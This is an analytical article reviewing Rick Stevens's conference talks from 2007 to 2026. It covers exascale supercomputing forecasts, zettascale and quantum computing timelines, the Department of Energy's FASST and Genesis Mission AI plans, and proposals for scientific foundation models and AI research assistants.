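# Rick Stevens's conference talks on AI for science, from exascale simulation to AI agents

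## Stevens, the supercomputing conferences and the exascale programme

Rick Stevens is a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory outside Chicago, and one of the planners of the current generation of American supercomputers. He speaks often at conferences on high-performance computing (HPC), the use of very large machines made of many linked processors, traditionally to simulate physical systems. From 2019 onwards, his talks turned from simulation to artificial intelligence, first to machine learning, then to language models, and by 2025 to agents, AI systems that plan and carry out many steps of research by themselves. Because he also helps plan what the Department of Energy builds, the talks are a fairly good record of what one part of the US government came to expect from AI in science.

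Stevens joined Argonne National Laboratory in 1982, according to its biographical page *Rick Stevens*. He is now Argonne's associate laboratory director for computing, environment and life sciences, and a professor of computer science at the University of Chicago. His research leans towards biology, including cancer and infectious disease. *Decoding the Genesis Mission* (2026), the announcement of an online talk, calls him "a key architect" of the Genesis Mission, the programme to speed up research with AI that the US government ordered in November 2025. Event publicity is weak evidence for that claim, but a Department of Energy conference poster (2026) names him as director of the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), the group of laboratories, companies and universities that builds the mission's AI models.

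### What an exascale machine is for

A typical simulation divides its subject, say the atmosphere or the inside of an engine, into small cells and stores a few numbers for each, such as temperature and pressure. The computer then uses the equations of physics to calculate how every cell changes over a short time step, and repeats this for millions of steps. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many, and the time step usually has to halve too, so the work grows sixteenfold. At that rate, a machine a thousand times faster improves the resolution less than sixfold, which partly explains why researchers keep wanting faster machines.

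Exascale means at least 10^18 arithmetic operations per second, normally counted on 64-bit numbers, which hold about sixteen decimal digits. In the Exascale Computing Project's *Exascale Day Audio*, Stevens describes it as "a billion things computing at a billion times per second".

Simulating the collapse of a massive star's core, which sets off a supernova, needs such speed. To model the explosion properly, a simulation has to resolve how the core's magnetic field evolves, at a much finer resolution than the programs of the 2000s could manage. Simon, Zacharia and Stevens (2007), in *Modeling and Simulation at the Exascale for Energy and the Environment*, estimated that one such run, roughly 10^24 operations, would take about eight weeks on an exascale machine if the program reached 20% of the machine's full speed. A petascale machine, the fastest kind that anyone was then about to install,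 is a thousand times slower and would have needed more than 150 years. Astrophysicists also want many runs, for different kinds of stars.

The 20% may be optimistic. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, rates machines by Linpack, a test that solves a large set of linear equations and suits the hardware well. A second test, HPCG, moves data more like many simulations do. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the machine that led the list in November 2026 reached 2.198 exaflops (10^18 operations per second) on Linpack but only 22 petaflops, or 1% as much, on HPCG. A machine's Linpack speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast a particular simulation will run.

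### The town halls of 2007 and the long wait

In 2007 exascale computing was still a projection. The Department of Energy's computing research office had proposed a ten-year initiative to achieve it, and three of the department's laboratories held public meetings to gather support and ideas: Berkeley in April, Oak Ridge in May, and Argonne from May 31 to June 1. Stevens co-chaired the series with Horst Simon of Berkeley and Thomas Zacharia of Oak Ridge. About 450 researchers from universities, laboratories and companies attended. Each meeting lasted a day and a half, with invited talks followed by breakout groups on five fields of application (climate, energy, biology, socioeconomics and astrophysics) and four technical areas.

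The method was to ask scientists what they would do with a much faster machine. Every group worked through the same eight questions, including what was feasible in five to ten years, what the main risks were, and who was missing from the discussion. Three of the eight assumed faster development or more money: how to accelerate the work, what acceleration would achieve, and how much investment it would take. None was about whether the same money would do more good spent on something else. The resulting report is a rich catalogue of uses, but this method was never going to produce a recommendation against building the machines. The report also has no section on AI, as Stevens himself pointed out in 2019.

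Simon and colleagues forecast exascale machines by about 2022 if the industry carried on as usual, or by about 2017 with enough investment. They expected each machine to cost $100 million to $200 million and have 10 to 100 million processor cores.

A round of workshops on individual fields followed. The Department of Energy's *Scientific Grand Challenges Workshop Series* lists Stevens as chair of the one on computer architecture, held in San Diego in December 2009, with Andrew White of Los Alamos National Laboratory as co-chair. The two then presented the laboratories' joint plan. Their October 2010 slides, *A DOE Laboratory plan for providing exascale applications and technologies*, show how Stevens argued for big machines before AI became the main subject of his talks. The case rested on simulating regional climate, the behaviour of nuclear fuel, cleaner engines and carbon storage. According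 to one slide, full quantum simulations of catalysts could then handle about 1,000 atoms, a particle 3 nanometres across. Useful catalyst design needed 10,000 atoms, which Stevens and White described as achievable at exascale.

Under the plan, the machines would arrive in 2018 and a full set of scientific programs would be ready by 2020. Electricity was the main constraint. The leading system of 2009 drew 6 megawatts for 2 petaflops, and the goal for 2018 was five hundred times the speed for about 20 megawatts, or roughly 150 times as much computing per watt.

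The machines came later than that. In his 2023 slides, *Exascale and then what…*, Stevens lists the three American exascale systems by year of delivery: Frontier (at Oak Ridge) in 2021, and Aurora (at Argonne) and El Capitan (at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory) in 2023. Argonne had earlier called its machine Aurora 21. Even after delivery, a machine can take a long time to reach its rated speed. In *ISC'24 recap*, a Microsoft employee's account of a May 2024 conference, Lockwood (2024) counts two exaflop systems on the TOP500, so at least one of the three was not yet among them.

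So the "business as usual" date of 2022 was about right, and the accelerated dates of 2017 and 2018 were several years too early. It is hard to tell how much time the public programme saved, if any. But chips were running into physical limits in those years. The 2010 slides quote the computer scientist Kurt Keutzer, who called the turn to parallel processors "a retreat". Without the programme, the machines might have come even later.

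The forecasts of the machines' design were less accurate about the number and speed of nodes, the separate computers that make up each machine. Stevens and White expected between 100,000 and a million nodes, each running at 15 teraflops (15 trillion operations per second) at most. Aurora has 10,624 nodes and a peak of at least 2 exaflops, or nearly 190 teraflops per node. The difference lies mostly in graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Each Aurora node has six. Companies also train AI models on GPUs, so the simulation programme's eventual design suited AI too.

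By 2023 Stevens was asking in the same slides what the field still had to do to "make good on the promises we made". His examples include OpenMC, a program that simulates the random paths of individual particles through a nuclear reactor. Engineers regard the method as the most accurate available, but it had needed too much computing power for many design problems. Stevens credits GPUs with making it practical for many more of them.

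### The conferences and Stevens's place on their programmes

SC, held each November in the United States, is the largest of the venues. Diachin's *HPC Ignites* (2025) reports more than 16,500 attendees and 524 exhibitors at SC25 in St. Louis. ISC, its European counterpart, meets in Hamburg. insideHPC's *ISC 2026 Conference Announces Keynote from Dr. Martin Schulz* (2026) dates ISC to 1986 and describes it as Europe's most attended HPC event, though it is far smaller than SC, with about 3,400 registrations in 2024. PASC is a European conference on scientific computing, and PEARC is an American conference for people who run university computing services.

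The HPC User Forum is a smaller meeting run by Hyperion Research, a market analysis firm. Vendors sponsor it and get short "technology showcase" slots between the talks. The agenda for the September 2026 meeting at Argonne listed Intel and HPE, which built Aurora, among the sponsors (HPC User Forum, 2026). The newest venue is the yearly conference of the Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC), an international group that works on large AI models for science. Stevens co-founded the consortium in 2023.

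A talk's standing at these events depends on its slot. The main keynote is a single talk for the whole conference, and at SC it is open to every registered attendee and exhibitor. A plenary is also for everyone and is often a panel. Invited talks in the main programme rank next, and the conference committee picks their speakers. Focus sessions and workshops rank below those. They run in parallel and draw people who already work on the topic. Workshops also invite speakers, so "invited talk" can mean either a prominent talk in the main programme or a workshop talk for specialists.

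| Event | Stevens's slot |
|---|---|
| PASC23, 2023 | Public lecture |
| ISC 2024, Hamburg, May 2024 | 15-minute talk in a focus session |
| TPC25, San Jose, July 2025 | Opening keynote |
| SC25, St. Louis, November 2025 | Invited talk in a workshop |
| TPC26, Baltimore, May–June 2026 | Keynote, and moderator of the opening panel |
| HPC User Forum, Argonne, September 2026 | 30-minute talk, by video link |

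Stevens had modest slots at the two big general conferences. ISC High Performance's *Trustworthy AI for Science* (2024) lists him as the last of four speakers, at 6:05 p.m. Kathy Yelick of the University of California, Berkeley, gave the hour-long main keynote that morning (ISC High Performance, *Conference Keynote*, 2024). At SC25, the futurist Thomas Koulopoulos gave the main keynote, and the plenary panel was about quantum computing.

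The SC25 programme lists *Reinventing Discovery* (Stevens, 2025) under a workshop on scalable algorithms, although the third sentence of the abstract opens with "This keynote". The abstract probably predates the workshop. Stevens had opened TPC25 four months earlier with a keynote of the same title, according to AIwire's *TPC 2025 Session Overview* (2025). Both keynotes in the table were at the conference of the consortium he helped to found.

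### The trade press

Most people who know these talks know them from a few specialist news sites. Three of them, HPCwire, AIwire and BigDATAwire, belong to Tabor Communications. HPCwire has covered supercomputers since 1987 and calls itself the field's publication of record. AIwire covers AI in science and engineering, and BigDATAwire (formerly Datanami) covers data tools for business and research. A fourth site, The Next Platform, covers chips and system design in more depth. Its readers are architects, engineers and investors, according to SC26's *Media Partners*, a page on which the sites describe themselves. All four are official media partners of SC.

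insideHPC began in 2006. When the HPC veteran Rich Brueckner bought it four years later, insideHPC (2010) put its traffic at about 800,000 page views a month and counted the managers of supercomputing centres among its readers. The owner is now insideHPC Media LLC, which folded a sister site on AI into it in October 2025. Its ties to the events are looser than Tabor's, but they exist. An interview with Stevens that insideHPC (2023) published was done on behalf of Hyperion Research, and took as its starting point a talk he had given at a Hyperion event.

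Tabor is a business partner of TPC. In March 2025 Tabor Communications (2025) announced that it would "produce and promote" TPC25, and its chief executive, Tom Tabor, called the consortium "the point of the spear" in AI for science. On the same day BigDATAwire, one of the company's own sites, ran *The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Has Cleared the Tower* (2025), a feature that likened the consortium to a Saturn V rocket leaving the launch pad. AIwire's report on the opening keynote that July therefore came from the company producing the conference. Such reports are probably reliable on what Stevens said, but they are a poor source of criticism, and their praise should carry little weight.

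### Stevens's institutional interest

Stevens speaks as an official whose laboratory stands to receive much of the money he argues for. This was already true in 2007, when three laboratories convened the town halls. Two of them, Oak Ridge and Argonne, each later housed one of the three exascale machines. It is at least as true of AI. The abstract of his 2024 ISC High Performance talk, *The Decade Ahead*, presents FASST, an AI programme that the Department of Energy was then trying to launch; the consortium he co-founded; and AuroraGPT, a project to build AI models for science that shares its name with Argonne's supercomputer.

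The Department of Energy has since announced $30 million for ModCon, with Stevens as principal investigator, though its award list states that selection is not yet a commitment to pay. The department's other laboratories are partners, so Argonne will presumably receive only part of the money. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science* reports that the laboratory has a role in more than a dozen funded projects.

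None of this makes his claims wrong, and the same job gives him an early look at machines and models that most of his audience has not used. His job matters most when judging what he says about scale and urgency, because a budget request depends on both. The 2007 report, written by people who ran three of the laboratories' computing programmes, closed with a warning that "every minute will count".

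Other scientists also have a stake in the answer, because money for AI may come out of their budgets. In November 2026 the Genesis Mission's director, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the programme (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

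## The talks of 2019 to 2023: machine learning, then language models

### "AI for Science", July 2019

On July 30, 2019, Stevens opened PEARC19 in Chicago with a keynote, "AI for Science". HPCwire (2019) began its report with his claim that AI was about to transform science, followed by his warning that "we gotta play it cool". Stevens recalled that the 2007 exascale report had left out AI, and said that doing so in 2019 would be irresponsible.

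Much of the talk compared two traditions in AI. Symbolic AI derives conclusions from facts and rules that people have written in logical form. Argonne had a leading group in this field from the 1960s to the mid-2000s. In 1996 its program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years. The proof took eight days on a computer with 30 megabytes of memory. Progress in the field was slow after that. Machine learning, which adjusts a model's parameters until it fits a large set of examples, had done much better in recent years. On ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs, error rates fell from over 25% before 2012 to under 5% in 2015, lower than the human error rate.

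Stevens wanted systems that learn from both theory and data, rather than from data alone. *AI for Science* (Stevens, 2019), the slides from a version of the talk he gave some weeks earlier, mentions quantum mechanics and general relativity as theories that such a system should take in directly. A symbolic program needs little data, and a person can check each of its steps, but someone has to encode the knowledge first. Machine learning can handle noisy measurements and images that can't be reduced to rules, but it needs a great many examples and its results come without explanations. Mathematics now comes close to combining the two approaches, with language models writing proofs and a symbolic program checking every step. This is harder in the laboratory sciences, because no program can check a claim about a living cell in that way.

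In the talk, Stevens described a "flipped scientific method", in which "experiments are the last resort". His example was drug discovery, which the slides show as a loop. One model proposes new molecules. Others predict how well each would work, how safe it would be and how the body would handle it. The program discards the poor candidates and estimates how uncertain it is about the rest. It then decides whether a supercomputer simulation or a laboratory test, preferably run by a robot, would improve its predictions enough to be worth the time. The results go back into training, and the loop repeats. Predictions take a short, fixed time. Simulations and experiments are slow, so the loop runs faster when it needs fewer of them.

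Stevens named several limits of deep learning that matter for this loop. It "requires too much data to be the long-term solution", he said. It also could not explain what it had learned in terms that scientists could use, and researchers still needed models "to tell us how confident they are in their predictions". If a system runs experiments only when its models' predictions have low confidence, it will skip the experiments it most needs when the models assign high confidence to wrong predictions. The need for data matters too, because for many problems the training data can only come from experiments.

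The data problem remains in at least one of his own examples. The 2019 slides include models that predict a tumour's response to a drug from the tumour's gene activity and the drug's chemical structure. Seven years later, the Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, a budget request for 2027, lists limited data and untested models as "huge challenges" for AI in cancer research. It presents IMPROVE, a project Stevens leads that compares such models, as a way to overcome them.

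The keynote also included a forecast for the ten years to 2029. HPCwire quoted four points: learned models would begin to replace data, AI would reshape how scientists run experiments, theory would become training data for AI, and AI would be a common part of laboratory work. The slides list two more: simulation and AI would merge, and AI would help pursue many questions "semi-autonomously at scale". HPCwire's quotation has an ellipsis where these two points would come, so Stevens probably made them in Chicago. His later talks are largely about these two points.

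AI in the laboratory is already common. The 2027 budget request describes work merging simulation and AI that should let engineers design the magnetic confinement for stellarators, a type of fusion device, ten times faster without losing accuracy. Agencies choose their best examples for budget requests, but this is roughly the kind of result Stevens had in mind. Replacing data with models looks like the weakest of the six points so far, given the state of the cancer work.

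### The new town halls

The practical purpose of the talk was to recruit participants for four planned "AI for Science" town halls, modelled on those of 2007. Stevens's slides begin with the plans for these meetings and end with "Come to a Townhall and tell us what you need!" HPCwire said little about this purpose in its report on the talk, but covered it in an interview with Stevens that year, *AI is the Next Exascale*. The interview was about the Department of Energy's effort to develop first a strategy and then an implementation plan for AI, much like the exascale initiative.

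That headline goes further than the official position did. Jeff Nichols of Oak Ridge, who co-chaired the series with Stevens and Kathy Yelick, told the department's advisory committee in September that the organisers wanted ideas for "the next big thing, complementing exascale" (Nichols 2019, *AI for Science Town Halls*). He may have said "complementing" because no exascale machine had yet arrived and the department still needed support to finish the machines.

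Stevens had expected about 200 people at each meeting. The Department of Energy's official report, *AI for Science*, counts more than 1,000 across the four, held from July to October at Argonne, Oak Ridge, Berkeley and Washington. Stevens later put the total at over 1,300. The attendance is good evidence of interest, but weaker evidence on whether AI deserved the money more than other research did. The 2007 meetings had the same weakness. In September 2020 an advisory subcommittee recommended a major programme.

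### From many models to a few

Between 2021 and 2023, Stevens gave several versions of a talk on what should follow exascale. The programme for SPLASH, a conference on software and programming languages, lists an early version in October 2021 under the title "Exascale and then what?" (SPLASH, 2021). Another version was the opening keynote at a meeting of IXPUG, a group for users of Intel's high-performance hardware, held at Argonne on September 28, 2022, according to its agenda (IXPUG, 2022).

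In that keynote, *Where are we headed in HPC + AI for Scientific Discovery*, Stevens asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, "What is the most important application for Exascale Computers?" He also showed a program for solving quadratic equations, credited to GPT-3. He compiled it on his laptop and ran it, and it gave the correct answer. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, so this may have been the first time some of the audience had seen a language model do useful work.

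Stevens's 2019 slides listed eighteen AI projects at Argonne, each with its own target, such as tracking storms or finding materials for solar cells. By 2022 he expected "small numbers of very powerful general-purpose models" that scientists would then specialise. He had several reasons. A network trained on many tasks together often does better at each than a network trained on that task alone. Specialising a large model also takes much less work than training a new one. Google, for example, made Minerva, a mathematics model, by training its general model PaLM further on mathematical text. Larger models also gained new abilities. GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, could take on a new task from a description in the prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so.

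Large language models partly address the worry about data that Stevens raised in 2019. They need far more data than older models, but most of it is ordinary text and code, and a scientist may then need only a modest number of specialised examples.

Size also explains why most of these models were private. The slides give the number of operations needed to train a model on one token as 6N + 12LHQT, where N is the number of parameters. The second term is for comparing tokens with one another, and depends on the number of layers (L), the number of attention units in each layer (H), the size of those units (Q) and the length of the text (T). In very large models the first term dominates. Stevens put GPT-4 at about a trillion parameters, or about 6 × 10^12 operations per token. Training it on a trillion tokens would then take 6 × 10^24 operations, or about ten weeks on a machine that sustained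 a full exaflop, and the largest models train on several trillion. Few organisations could afford such training, and in 2023 nearly all of those that did it were companies.

His forecast about concentration has held up well. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But the models are less closed than he implied. Several companies, many of them Chinese, now publish the parameters of very large models, so a laboratory can adapt one without paying for the original training. His remark that language models were "not yet very good at reasoning and math" became outdated fastest, as they now prove new theorems.

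### Slides, abstract and press report

In May 2023 Jeffrey Burt reported on a webinar version of the talk for The Next Platform, under the headline *The Roads To Zettascale And Quantum Computing Are Long And Winding*. The article starts with the delays to the exascale machines and Stevens's expectation that the next steps would take 15 to 20 years or more, then turns to AI, which Burt describes as central to the talk. That order suits the site's readers, but it makes Stevens seem mainly concerned with when the machines will arrive.

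Stevens's slides for that year's ModSim, a workshop on predicting how computer systems will perform, include a long section on AI before they turn to quantum computers and zettascale. He suggests that foundation models could write protocols for laboratory robots and, with more research, generate hypotheses. He calls them the closest things yet built that "hint at the possibility of Artificial General Intelligence". He also introduces FASST as a programme the department was already developing. None of this is in Burt's article, though Stevens may have left some of it out of the webinar.

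In *A View of Post-Exascale Computational Science*, the abstract of his public lecture at PASC23, Stevens (2023) also puts language models first. The abstract gives no dates or costs, and it credits quantum computers with "potential to greatly impact computational science". It doesn't show how sceptical he was about them in the ModSim slides, where he wrote "we probably need to curb the enthusiasm a bit".

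### 64-bit or low precision

Simulation and AI need different arithmetic. Rounding errors can build up over a simulation's many time steps, so many programs need 64-bit numbers to keep the errors small. AI models can use 16-bit numbers and often 8-bit ones. The area of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a chip can hold many more low-precision circuits. Shorter numbers are also quicker to fetch from memory. According to the ModSim slides, exascale designs were 20 to 40 times faster at running AI models than at 64-bit matrix arithmetic. But space and power on a chip are limited, so adding low-precision circuits leaves less room for 64-bit ones, and vice versa.

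Every computing centre therefore had to decide how much to favour AI. Stevens called the right ratio "the open question". The centres may have less choice than this suggests. *Ride the Wave*, a paper on the website of Jack Dongarra, one of the founders of the TOP500, describes scientific computing as "a specialized, policy-driven niche" on hardware that manufacturers design for much larger markets. A government that pays for its own processors can still get a fast 64-bit machine, as China did with LineShine, which is at the top of the list. LineShine has no GPUs because American export controls kept them from its builders, as 翁 reports.

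In the webinar, Stevens described a successor to Aurora with eight times its power. Argonne would ask for proposals in autumn 2024 and install the machine by 2028 or 2029. The ModSim slides list 2028 targets of 10 exaflops at 64-bit precision, about five times Aurora's peak, and more than 100 exaflops at low precision.

Harms and Childers (2024), in *ALCF-4 Design Review Technical Requirements Overview*, describe the plan as it stood a year later. Argonne wanted five to ten times Aurora's performance on real applications, and more than 4 exaflops, which is only about twice Aurora's peak if that figure refers to 64-bit speed. It also invited designs with specialised AI hardware. In the webinar, Stevens had suggested a permanent base of power, cooling and optical connections, with computing modules that the laboratory could replace every two years. This idea remained almost unchanged in the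 requirements, where Harms and Childers asked vendors for rolling upgrades over 10 to 15 years.

The date looks doubtful for Argonne. The 2027 budget request supports the next machines at Berkeley and Oak Ridge at their "baseline" levels, meaning they have an approved cost and schedule, but lists Argonne's only as an upgrade project. The forecast was reasonable for the department as a whole, since Oak Ridge's machine, Discovery, will arrive in 2028, according to insideHPC's *OLCF Issues Call for Mod/Sim Proposals for Next-Gen ‘Discovery’ Supercomputer* (2026).

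Argonne National Laboratory has moved faster on machines for AI, at least in its announcements. Its *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, from October 2025, announced Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Equinox, with 10,000. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives their combined speed as up to 2.2 zettaflops, and notes that this is AI performance and not comparable with the TOP500. That is 20 petaflops per chip, Nvidia's most favourable rating, which is for 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the combined speed would be roughly an eighth as high, or a little over a quarter of a zettaflop.

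Even the lower figure is well above the 2028 target and close to the "half a zettaflop" that Stevens had thought possible in two or three hardware generations. But both figures depend on the machines being built. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described Oak Ridge's Lux, which opened in November 2026, as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, so Equinox is probably late.

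*Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Argonne asked companies how they might help build a centre with 100,000 GPUs, the same size as Solstice, the larger machine. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. If this is the same project, Argonne announced Solstice well before it had the financing, which it still needs.

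### Zettascale

Stevens's dates varied somewhat from one version to the next, and depended heavily on the kind of arithmetic.

| Forecast | IXPUG, September 2022 | Webinar, spring 2023 | ModSim, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision zettascale | By 2030, perhaps earlier | Possible by the end of the decade | Planning target for 2032 |
| 64-bit zettascale | No date | Not before about 2035 | 2038 "plausible" |
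| Quantum computing | 20 to 50 years | 15 to 20 years for wide use | No date |

Stevens was more cautious about 64-bit zettascale than Intel, which in 2021 had talked of reaching it in 2027. He expected it to take 15 to 20 years, in three or four steps, each a five- to tenfold improvement.

Even 2038 now looks too early for a 64-bit zettascale machine. It would have to be about 455 times as fast as the fastest machine of November 2026, and about 50 times as fast as all 500 machines on the list together, which reach 19.57 exaflops by the figures 翁 gives. The top speed would have to grow by about 67% a year to reach zettascale by 2038. It has grown by about 17% a year since mid-2022, when Frontier led with 1.1 exaflops.

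Demand for computing has not slowed, but Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, reports that AI data centres are buying the new hardware while the TOP500 has its fewest new systems in 33 years. This fits Stevens's view that low-precision computing would reach the milestone first. It also makes his 64-bit date harder to meet, because that date depended on steady investment in high-precision machines. The ModSim slides suggest another route, in which surrogate models make some simulations a thousand times faster on existing machines.

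### The price of a quantum calculation

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and for a few kinds of problem it should need far fewer steps than an ordinary machine. Qubits make frequent errors, so building one reliable qubit takes about 3,000 physical ones, by the estimate in the ModSim slides. Stevens calculated that useful problems would take 1,000 to 10,000 reliable qubits and up to a trillion operations in sequence. At a microsecond each, a trillion operations take about 12 days. The machines of 2023 had around 100 qubits and could run around 100 operations.

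He also doubted that many problems would suit quantum computers. Loading a large data set takes time in proportion to its size, which can cancel the advantage. Most known quantum algorithms also offer too small a speed-up to beat a supercomputer in practice.

In the webinar he expressed this in dollars. Two weeks of computing time on an exascale machine cost about $7 million. One problem on a quantum computer with as many as 10 million qubits could cost $5 billion to $20 billion, roughly 700 to 2,900 times as much. He saw this as a reason to keep investing in ordinary computers while quantum ones develop.

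The comparison is probably unfair to quantum computers. His figure of $7 million for two weeks on an exascale machine comes to about $900 million over five years, so it seems to spread the price of the machine over all its users. The larger figures make more sense if the entire price of the machine is charged to one problem. If a quantum computer cost $20 billion and ran for five years, a two-week problem would cost about $150 million on the same basis as the exascale run. That is still about twenty times as much, so his conclusion may well hold, but with a much smaller gap.

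His timescale for quantum computing also shortened, from 20–50 years in September 2022 to 15–20 years the following spring, though one estimate was for wide use and the other for a "long-term play", which are not quite the same. In a March 2023 interview with insideHPC, he discussed what million-qubit systems might do in the supercomputing centres of 2040. The Department of Energy has started to prepare for such systems. Under its 2027 budget request, it would expand its quantum testbeds and explore a quantum computing facility for outside researchers.

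## The ISC 2024 talk: foundation models, AI assistants and risks

On May 13, 2024, Stevens had a fifteen-minute slot at ISC in Hamburg to explain what the Department of Energy wanted to do with AI over the next decade. He presented FASST (Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology), a programme the department had announced five days earlier. The main press account of the talk is AIwire's *The Future of AI in Science* (2024). Later that month, Stevens presented the same plan to a federal advisory committee, with many more numbers, in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*.

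### Six areas, and how many models

The 2019 town halls had sorted their ideas by field of application, but the laboratories' 2022 workshops sorted theirs by what the AI does. *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, 2023), which Stevens co-wrote, explains that several techniques had matured in the meantime and could each serve many fields.

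| Area | What the AI does | Stevens's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Property inference and inverse design | Predicts how a material or molecule will behave, or works back from the wanted behaviour to a design | Energy storage, proteins, polymers |
| Autonomous discovery | Plans experiments that robots carry out | Materials, chemistry, biology |
| Surrogates | Imitates a simulation at much lower cost | Climate ensembles |
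| Software engineering | Writes, translates and speeds up programs | Code translation, quantum programs |
| Prediction and control | Helps to run complicated equipment | Accelerators, reactors, the power grid |
| Scientific knowledge | Draws on the literature to suggest hypotheses and theories | Hypothesis formation, mathematics |

Argonne National Laboratory assigned at least four of these areas to particular meetings when it announced the workshop series, so the organisers chose much of the framework before anyone arrived. AIwire, however, reported that the workshops "decided on" the areas.

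At ISC, Stevens proposed one foundation model for each area: "Not many models, not tiny models, not one model for every data set." A single model for inverse design, for example, would cover batteries, proteins and polymers. The number of models was not fully settled. In the slides for the advisory committee, one diagram has two models, one for open science and one for national security, and another slide describes eleven, mostly divided by subject, such as particle physics or carbon management. Models divided by subject are probably easier to build, because scientists collect their data by subject, but they allow less of the sharing between fields that the six areas were meant to encourage.

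Lockwood, who was in the audience, thought Stevens had skipped the more basic question of what a foundation model for science could do that GPT-4 or Claude could not. He expected better results from adapting existing models or training small ones on good data. He also suspected that some of the enthusiasm for huge scientific models was a way to justify buying huge machines.

Stevens had given an answer eight months earlier, at a Senate hearing. In *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023), he advised researchers to use commercial systems as much as possible, but gave three reasons for going beyond them. He said that companies would never train their models deeply on the department's experimental and simulation data, that critical uses needed models with known training data, and that classified work needed powerful models inside secure sites.

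These are good reasons for the laboratories to have their own models, but weaker reasons to train a trillion-parameter model from scratch. A laboratory can adapt an open model and run it on a secure machine. Only the need to know all the training data clearly favours training from scratch, and a smaller model could meet that need too.

Argonne planned a series of models ranging from 7 billion to a trillion parameters (Foster, 2024, *AuroraGPT*). The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes the project more modestly, as a pilot to improve the methods scientists can use to build such models.

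### "Zettascale now"

For surrogates, Stevens's slide reads "1000x faster => Zettascale now". A zettascale machine would be a thousand times faster than an exascale one. If a surrogate gives the same answer as an exascale simulation in a thousandth of the time, it does the equivalent of zettascale work on an existing machine. A simulation that takes a day would take 86 seconds. A year earlier, Stevens had forecast that a true 64-bit zettascale machine would not arrive before about 2035, which made surrogates an attractive shortcut.

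Speed-ups of this size do occur, and Carter and colleagues cite examples from 100 times to more than a billion times in fields that include cosmology, earthquakes and fluid flow. But they warn that surrogates trained on data alone tend to be inaccurate outside the range of their training examples, and often break physical rules such as conservation laws. The inaccuracy is a serious limit, because scientists often want a supercomputer to study conditions that nobody has simulated before. Engineers can build the known physics into a surrogate, which makes it more reliable in new conditions but usually slower.

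Generating the training examples also takes computing time, since they usually come from the full simulation. Suppose a team runs 1,000 full simulations to train a surrogate that is 1,000 times faster, then uses it for 100,000 predictions. The total computing time is about that of 1,100 full simulations, so the overall speedup is about 90 times. The speedup is smaller still if the surrogate replaces only part of the program, because the rest runs at its old speed.

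The claim is reasonable for a climate ensemble, in which researchers run one model many times with slightly different starting conditions, but it doesn't hold for the first simulation of its kind. Earlier slides by Stevens, Carter and colleagues in *AI for Science, Energy and Security* use the more careful wording "Effective Zettascale on Exa".

### How long a trillion parameters would take

AIwire reported Stevens's estimate that training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take several months on a 10-exaflop machine. At about six operations per parameter per token, as in his earlier talks, the total is

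10^12 × (2 × 10^13) × 6 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

At 10^19 operations per second, this takes 1.2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 139 days. The slides for the advisory committee use a rounder figure, "10 EF for 100 days". That is enough for about 14 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion that Stevens gave for GPT-4 and Llama 3.

The estimate assumes that the machine sustains 10 exaflops throughout. At the HPC User Forum in September 2024, Stevens reported that Aurora had reached 10.6 exaflops in an AI speed test using 89% of its nodes (*ANL History and the Big Picture AI Landscape*, Stevens 2024). Training a language model is usually less efficient than such a test. Foster's slides include one by Stevens that starts from the speed at which Aurora's chips multiply 16-bit matrices, 22.9 exaflops for the whole machine, and assumes that training would reach about 40% of that. At the resulting 9.2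 exaflops, training the same model would take 151 days. So Stevens's 10 exaflops probably already allows for the lower efficiency of training. If it doesn't, training at 40% of 10 exaflops would take almost a year.

Breakdowns would add to this. Slides from EVL (2024), a visualisation laboratory at the University of Illinois Chicago, cite a failure about every three hours on the 16,384 GPUs that Meta used to train Llama 3. At the same rate per chip, Aurora's 63,744 GPUs would have a failure about every 46 minutes, and each failure can erase the work done since the model was last saved. Stevens also gave a short talk at ISC about Aurora's TOP500 result, and Lockwood concluded from it that the machine was still some way from running stably at full scale.

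Such a run would also keep every other scientist off Aurora for months. Stevens therefore wanted separate machines for AI, with 200 exaflops of low-precision speed within a few years, about ten times what the department had. The aim was to train about ten frontier models a year. Ten runs of the size he described would need 38 exaflops sustained all year, or 95 exaflops of rated speed at 40% efficiency, which is about half of what he requested. Some extra capacity is sensible, because experiments and failed runs also use a lot of computing.

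Data may have been the harder problem. Stevens outlined a target of 1,000 trillion tokens in five years, more than 60 times his figure for GPT-4, and warned that slow data preparation would delay everything else. His breakdown included 42 trillion tokens of mathematics, far more than people have written, so computers would presumably have to generate most of it.

### The assistant, and who checks its work

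The AI assistant impressed AIwire more than any other part of the talk. Stevens wanted it to be available to a scientist at any hour: "You can email it, text it, video it, yell at it." Given a high-level instruction, the assistant would work out what the scientist wanted and pursue it, checking in when necessary. By contrast, the chatbots of 2024 mostly answered a question and then waited for the next one. Stevens mentioned a project called Astral that was working on the idea.

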